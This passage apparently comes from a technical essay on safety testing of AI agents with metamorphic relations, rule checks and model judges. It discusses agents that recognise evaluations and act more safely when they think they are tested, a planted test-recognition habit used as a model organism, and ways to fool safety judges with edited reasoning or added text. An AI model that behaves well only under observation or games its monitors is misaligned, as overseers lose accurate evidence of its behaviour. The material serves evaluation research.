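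Planted faults can also reveal what the method misses. If the tester makes the agent change a permission and no relation is violated, the comparison has a gap that more paraphrases won't fix.

### Harm that the source tasks don't contain

A metamorphic relation can reveal a danger only if the source task, or the change made to it, contains that danger. If every test server has two copies of the database, rewording the request won't show what the agent does when there is only one copy.

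Suppose one task in 1,000 has this feature, and the agent does harm in 90% of its runs on such a task. A tester who picks 200 tasks at random has an 18% chance of including at least one such task. With four follow-up runs for each task, or 1,000 runs in total, the chance of including such a task and also seeing a disagreement is only about 8%.

Changing the environment is a better use of those runs. The tester can remove the second copy and apply a dependence relation: if the agent deleted the archive because another copy existed, it must keep the archive when there isn't one. This makes the rare situation common in the tests, but only if the tester thinks of it first.

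An automatic search may find situations that nobody thought of. One model is the genetic algorithm that Fluri and colleagues used on chess positions. For language-model systems, *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* describes SAGE, which uses adversarial agents to generate multi-turn tests from an application's policies. Those conversations could serve as source tasks for the metamorphic relations. For an agent on a server, a search would also need to vary the files, users and permissions, and it would need a signal that it was getting closer to harm. Disagreement between runs might provide that signal, but it would lead the search towards erratic behaviour and away from consistent harm.

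### Harm that appears late

Many tests stop long before an agent would stop in practice, which can make the agent look much safer than it is. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of making a destructive mistake at each step, it makes at least one in about 2% of 20-step runs and 39% of 500-step runs.

Some harm can't occur in a short run. Suppose an agent manages backups and keeps the seven most recent daily copies. If the database becomes corrupted and the agent doesn't check the copies, it overwrites the last good one seven days later. A six-day test would end before then and find nothing wrong, however the task was worded.

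The tester could start from a saved state in which six of the seven copies are already corrupted, or move the server's clock forward. The tester would also have to restore the conversation, because a week of reports that all is well may affect what the agent does next.

Long runs are also hard to compare. In Mehta's experiments, about half of Llama's tasks diverged at the second step, and a typical run took only about five steps. After hundreds of steps, two runs may be dealing with different files and problems, so the tester can compare them only on a few requirements, such as whether a good backup still exists. Zheng and colleagues note that current methods don't analyse trajectories coherently across turns.

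One proposal is to check relations while a system is in use, which would cover behaviour that no short test reaches. On a live server, the follow-up run would need a separate copy of the environment, because an agent can't delete the same archive twice. The copy would also have to reproduce what users and other programs do in the meantime.

### Agents that recognise a test

All of these comparisons assume that the agent behaves in a test as it would in real use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to recognise that an interaction is part of an evaluation rather than ordinary use. Leading models can distinguish records of evaluations from records of ordinary use much better than chance, and some reasoning models mention in their reasoning that a task looks like a test.

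An agent that recognises a test may not change its behaviour, but if it acts more safely, a metamorphic relation can miss what it does in real use. Suppose an agent deletes the backup in 30% of its runs in real use but in only 1% of the runs it recognises as tests. If it recognises the test each time, there is a 95% chance that five runs will all be safe, compared with 17% in real use. The source and follow-up runs agree because the agent saw the same signs of a test in both.

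*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* cites experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem in which changing a model's internal representation of being tested altered its safety behaviour, including how often it complied with harmful requests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* notes that the size and direction of the effect varied between models. Tests can therefore make some models look more dangerous than they are, though it is worse for safety when tests make a model look less dangerous than it is.

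Other experiments changed the model's written reasoning. According to the same paper, Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing thoughts about being evaluated changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the first study measured covert actions and the second measured answers to questions. The findings on actions are more relevant to agent testing.

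A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so searching its reasoning for remarks about tests isn't enough. To study this, researchers use a model with a planted habit of adding type hints when it takes a programming task to be an evaluation. Type hints are notes in the code about what kind of data a function expects. The researchers look for cases where the hints appear but the reasoning doesn't mention an evaluation. A tester could plant a similar habit in an agent to check whether it can tell that the test environment is a test.

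A metamorphic relation can also vary the signs that a scenario is a test. In the source run, for example, the server is called "test-vm-3" and its customers are "John Doe" and "Jane Doe". In the follow-up run, the names are realistic and everything else stays the same. If the agent spares the backup in the source run but deletes it in the follow-up run, its safe behaviour may have depended on those signs. The tester should repeat both versions to rule out chance.

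An agent may have a good reason to be less careful on a server called "test-vm-3", but not to be more careful there. The relation should therefore be directional, requiring that the agent do no more harm when the signs of a test are removed than when they are present.

An agent that behaves safely in both runs may have recognised both as tests, for example by noticing that the server has no other users or that every file dates from the same afternoon. Using copies of real tasks and environments makes this less likely, but they may contain private data.

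A tester can also compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use. Suppose the agent deletes files outside the temporary folders in 5% of its real runs but in none of 200 similar tests. Chance alone would almost never produce this difference. The tester would know that the test results don't describe how the agent behaves in use, but not whether the deletions were harmful or whether the tests were as similar as they seemed.

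## What does the method add to written rules and model judges?

Developers can already judge an agent's trajectory with written rules, model judges, classifiers trained for the purpose, or people. Each of these can judge a single run, but a metamorphic relation needs at least two. The extra runs are worthwhile only if they reveal harm that the other methods miss or mistakes that those methods make.

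### Written rules

A written rule is code that checks a trajectory for something specific, such as a refund issued without an eligibility check. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) record every model call and tool call in a trace, and their assertions stop the test if the trace differs from the expected behaviour. The developer has to specify that behaviour beforehand. The checks then run automatically whenever the agent changes, while tests from the user's point of view need people to evaluate the results. Kohl and colleagues also replace the language model with scripted replies to make tests repeatable. This helps find bugs in the surrounding software, but it can't show what the real model would delete.

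*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) compared rules and model judges on the same 400 runs of a simulated customer-service agent. A script produced 100 correct runs, and Mohammadi planted one fault in each of the other 300, so the correct verdict for each run was known. The faults concern company procedure, not safety, though some of them would cost money. The judges were small open models with 14 billion and 8 billion parameters.

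| Method | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Eight written rules | 67% | 0% |
| 14B judge, checking every step | 86% | 0% |
| Majority of three such checks | 84% | 1% |
| 14B judge, seeing only the request and final reply | 61% | 33% |
| 8B judge, checking every step | 99% | 100% |

The written rules caught every fault of four kinds but none of the other two kinds, which no rule covered. In one, the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy. In the other, it added an invented promise to its reply.

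Mohammadi later wrote a ninth rule that required the tools in a fixed order. It caught all 50 redundant lookups and flagged none of the correct runs, but those all followed the same script. When a language model drove the agent, the new rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original rules had passed. Like relations, rules can be too strict, and testing them on scripted runs won't reveal this.

### Model judges and human reviewers

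A model judge needs a policy or a description of what counts as harm, but not a list of forbidden actions. In Mohammadi's test, the larger judge caught all the redundant lookups when it checked every step, but it missed 41 of the 50 invented promises. It approved one run in which the agent told the customer it had cancelled a subscription, although the record showed no subscription. The rules and this judge together would have caught 259 of the 300 faults, only two more than the judge alone.

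The judge took about 10 seconds per run on one workstation. Taking the majority of three verdicts tripled the time and didn't help, because the judge usually made the same mistake each time. It caught 44 of 50 planted early stops, but only six of the model-driven agent's 13 faulty runs, which were all early stops that nobody had planted.

These judges are much weaker than the best current models. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations that include images, uses Claude Opus 5.5 as its judge. Manual review agreed with the judge's safety verdict on 269 of 300 conversations (89.7%).

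Human verdicts aren't a perfect standard either. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, two people independently labelled each of 160 agent runs safe or unsafe, and they agreed on 80% of the runs. The model judge, GPT-5.4, agreed with individual reviewers 78% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. But it also gave the opposite verdict on 19 of the 128 runs (15%) where both reviewers agreed, so differences of opinion between reviewers don't explain all of its mistakes.

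How often reviewers agree seems to depend on what they are judging. Reviewers for *AgentBoundary* gave identical scores 91.5% of the time for the risk of an agent's tool calls, but only 49.6% for the agent's helpfulness. Reviewers probably agree more easily on whether a tool call was dangerous than on whether the agent respected its limits throughout a conversation.

### Three systems from 2026

None of the three systems below uses metamorphic relations, but they show how testers now judge agent safety on a large scale.

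*ASEval* (Ma, Du et al., 2026) tested 11 language models in OpenClaw, software that lets a model run commands and edit files on a computer. It generated 1,512 conversations designed to lead the agent into harm. Most involve an attack, but some are just vague, such as a request to "clean up the workspace" that the agent may take as permission to delete too much. Claude Opus 4.5 then judged the complete record of each run, using a rubric of observable actions for each kind of harm, so an agent that refused in words but carried out the action still failed.

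To validate the judge's verdicts, Ma and colleagues labelled 200 runs by hand without seeing them. The judge flagged 48 of the 50 runs in which the intended harm occurred and wrongly flagged five of the other 150. Even with error rates this low, most flags would be false alarms if harm were rare. If 1% of runs were harmful, only about 23% of flagged runs would be harmful. The error rates may also differ outside the sample, because the researchers chose the runs partly by the judge's verdicts.

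*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses code instead. A language model writes a starting state and a Python check for each of 1,600 scenarios. The check uses the final state of the environment if that is enough to reach a verdict, and otherwise the tool calls. It uses the agent's reply only when the text is the harm, for example when it reveals a password.

The check always gives the same verdict on the same evidence, but it can be consistently wrong, and Feng and colleagues report no comparison with human labels. Their indirect evidence is that only 70.5% of runs passed the checks on ordinary tasks without an attack, and they acknowledge that a failure may come from a faulty check or starting state. The system can also miss harm because it relies on a second model, which steers each conversation towards the intended harm. If that model reports that it failed,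 the system skips the check and records no violation.

Feng and colleagues also trained a classifier on data from their tests. Such a classifier needs labelled examples for training, but then takes little compute to run. It reached 93.0% accuracy on their own data and caught 90.3% of the unsafe runs. On R-Judge, an older benchmark of agent records, its accuracy was only 61.7%. Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, was even less consistent. It caught 26% of the unsafe runs in Feng and colleagues' data and 100% in R-Judge, where its 53.7% accuracy implies that it also flagged nearly all the safe runs.

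The third system audits benchmarks. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, wanted to know how much unsafe behaviour remains after an agent's developer has learned everything a benchmark can teach. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model extracts a short safety rule from each benchmark case, and the researchers keep a small set that covers the whole benchmark.
2. Another prompt produces new scenarios, using the same tools as the benchmark.
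3. The agent attempts the scenarios, with the rules added to its instructions one at a time. After each addition, the system drops every scenario that the judge now considers safe.
4. Whatever is still unsafe at the end counts as behaviour that the benchmark did not cover.

Chen and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe patterns uncovered. The verdicts came from a small model trained to judge agent safety. Its reported accuracy is 91.5%, but the researchers didn't measure it on their new scenarios. When they repeated part of the test with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the ranking of the methods they compared stayed the same, but the numbers changed, with the uncovered share for email tasks falling from 56.4% to 45.8%.

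With GPT-5 as the agent, the uncovered share was between 6.6% and 13.4%. This is close to the judge's 8.5% error rate, so false alarms could account for much of it. A scenario has to look unsafe after every added rule to count, which would remove most random false alarms but not consistent ones.

The repetition also causes the opposite error. An agent that does harm in half its runs will probably act safely by chance after one of the additions, and the rule just added will appear to have worked. Rerunning the agent equally often without new rules would show how much of the improvement comes from the rules.

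The first two systems already have some of the runs a metamorphic test would need. Both produce altered versions of an ordinary task, but they judge each run separately. In about 460 of Ma and colleagues' test cases, the attack is hidden in a file or tool result while the user's messages stay harmless. A tester could compare each of these runs with a run on the original task and check whether the agent did anything new.

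### One deleted backup, five methods

In the disk-space example, the agent deletes an archive that turns out to be the only backup of the company's database. Each method would detect this under different conditions.

| Method | Catches the deletion if | Misses it if |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | The archive is on a list of files that the agent must not delete | Nobody thought to list it |
| Model judge | The record shows that there was no other copy | The agent never looked for one, so the record doesn't settle the question |
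| Trained classifier | Its training data included similar deletions | Deleting an old archive looks like routine cleaning |
| Human review | The reviewer searches the server for a second copy | Nobody reviews that run |
| Metamorphic relation | The agent deletes the archive only under some wordings | It deletes the archive under every wording |

A good model judge may flag the deletion of an archive called "db_backup" even if no written rule lists it. But if the file has an uninformative name and the agent deleted it without looking inside, the judge has little evidence that the deletion was unsafe. The metamorphic relation doesn't depend on the name, because it requires only that the archive survived one run and not the other.

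Someone still has to decide whether a flagged difference matters. A judge that sees both runs may find this easier, because the safe run shows that the agent could have freed the space without touching the archive. None of the studies described here tested whether seeing both runs makes judges more accurate.

### Testing the judge itself

A model judge also lacks a reliable oracle, so testers can apply metamorphic relations to it. The source input is a policy and a trajectory, and the output is a verdict. If the tester rewords the agent's messages or changes the trajectory's layout without altering any action, the verdict should stay the same. If the tester adds a harmful action, the judge should not rate the trajectory safer. These tests take much less work than testing the agent, because the trajectory already exists and nobody has to restore a server.

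Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, changed the policy and kept the trajectory fixed. They used up to 500 agent records from two safety benchmarks and four small judges, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Some rewrites changed the sentence structure, some swapped in equivalent terms, and others moved the exceptions to the front. Three annotators certified that each rewrite meant the same as the original. To allow for chance, the researchers calculated

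excess = share of verdicts changed by rewriting − share changed by repeating the same prompt.

The excess reached 9.1 percentage points. For three of the four judges, moving the exceptions had the worst effect. GPT-5.6-sol, a much larger model, showed no excess.

A judge that ignored the policy would pass this test, so Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. This changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe, as it should have. The researchers write that the judges react about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones, but the figures don't really support that.

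Depending on the judge, 18% to 43% of all changed verdicts occurred in clear cases when the policy was reworded without changing its meaning. A case was clear if its human label was the same under strict and lenient standards. Half the cases in this part of the study were ambiguous, compared with about a tenth of the full benchmark, so the share would be higher across the full benchmark.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) edited the agent's side of the record. A language model rewrote 16 transcripts from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, to insert subtle violations of the judge's rubric. As judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each missed two of the 16 violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 missed five. In the opposite test, which edited transcripts to satisfy the rubric, Gemini wrongly failed four of 16 transcripts and the other judges one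 each. The samples are too small to rank the judges. They were also laborious to make, because people had to correct 14 of the 16 harmful transcripts after the model edited them.

These tests are stricter than the directional relation, because they require a particular verdict on the edited transcript. Even a useless judge can satisfy the relation alone. Mohammadi's 8B judge flagged nearly everything, so adding a fault almost never changed its verdict from unsafe to safe. A better measure is how much more often a judge flags faulty runs than the correct runs they came from. The 14B judge that saw only the request and reply flagged 61% of the faulty runs, but the difference was just 16 percentage points. Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, so this judge received the same text with and without the fault. It flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with those faults, depending on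 the kind, and flagged the matching correct runs just as often.

Changes in presentation can also mislead judges, at least on chat replies. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed text before or after 600 replies without changing the replies. Most of the eight judges' verdicts barely changed. But one addition changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", compared with 0.5% disagreement when it judged the same text repeatedly. Another addition changed 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". Telling GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and grade only the harmful content reduced the 19.9% to 1.7%.

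For agents, the text most likely to mislead a judge may be the agent's own reasoning. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) changed only the stated reasoning in records of web tasks, keeping every action and observation the same, and judges then accepted many failed runs as successes. That study concerns task success, but a tester could check safety verdicts the same way. Ma and colleagues give their judge the agent's reasoning, while Feng and colleagues leave it out of the trajectory.

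Formatting tests also need a control. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests to chatbots, the judges in Dev and colleagues' study gave the expected verdict 50% to 62% of the time after changes in spacing or indentation. They did so only 68% of the time on exact copies, so the formatting changes did not cause most of the errors.

Choosing relations for a judge takes the same care as choosing them for an agent. For example, extra detail should lower a score for concision but may raise one for completeness. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) uses a language model to propose relations for each judge, then checks whether the relation fits what the judge is supposed to measure, whether the edited text contains the intended change, and whether the relation holds for that particular pair of texts. One of its relations is that adding belittling remarks to a neutral text must not lower the text's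 toxicity score.

They used such tests to rank 11 models as judges of whether a summary is faithful to its source. The ranking had a rank correlation of 0.85 with one based on human labels, where 1 would be a perfect match. The ranking from Dev and colleagues' tool, which applies the same fixed changes to every judge, had a correlation of 0.10. This suggests that relations can identify good judges without labelled data, though nobody has yet shown this for judges of agent safety.

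### Combining the methods, and what it costs

Rules and relations work well together because a rule can supply the safety predicate that a directional relation needs. For example, a rule can check whether the database still has a working backup after each run, and the relation compares the yes-or-no results.

Testing m tasks with k follow-up versions of each, and running every version r times, takes

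m(k + 1)r runs.

Running 100 tasks and four follow-ups to each, three times apiece, takes 100 × 5 × 3 = 1,500 runs. The median run in Feng and colleagues' tests used 155,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens. At the prices Dev and colleagues list for Claude Opus 4.5, such a run costs about 85 cents, so 1,500 would cost roughly $1,300. Some runs would cost far more, since one in 20 used at least 789,000 input tokens. If each record is 20,000 tokens long, having the same model read them all would add about $150. A person who needs 20 minutes to review each run would need 500 hours.

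So there is little reason not to have the model judge read every run. Relations save money by narrowing down which runs people should review. If 15 of the 100 tasks show a violation and a reviewer reads two conflicting runs from each, the review takes 10 hours.

Reviewing only the runs that disagree would miss many harmful cases. Ma and colleagues ran every test case three times. With their agent-specific attacks, the intended harm occurred at least once in 47.4% of cases and all three times in 21.8%, averaged over the models. The three runs therefore agreed in 46% of the cases with any harm. Changing the task as well as repeating it might expose some of these cases, but rules and judges still need to check the runs that agree.

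People should also review a random sample of the runs that no method flagged. If they read 60 and find no harm, the tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the unflagged runs are harmful.

Instead of follow-ups, the same budget of 1,500 runs could cover 500 different tasks with three repeats each. If the judge reliably recognises a kind of harm, the extra tasks will probably reveal more of it than follow-ups would. Follow-ups are better for harm that the judge tends to overlook, such as the loss of a file whose importance isn't apparent from the record.

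When a reviewer confirms that a violation was harmful, the tester can write a rule against it. After finding the deleted archive, for example, the tester could require that at least one backup of the database can still be restored after every run. Unlike the relation, the new rule will also catch an agent that deletes the archive every time.
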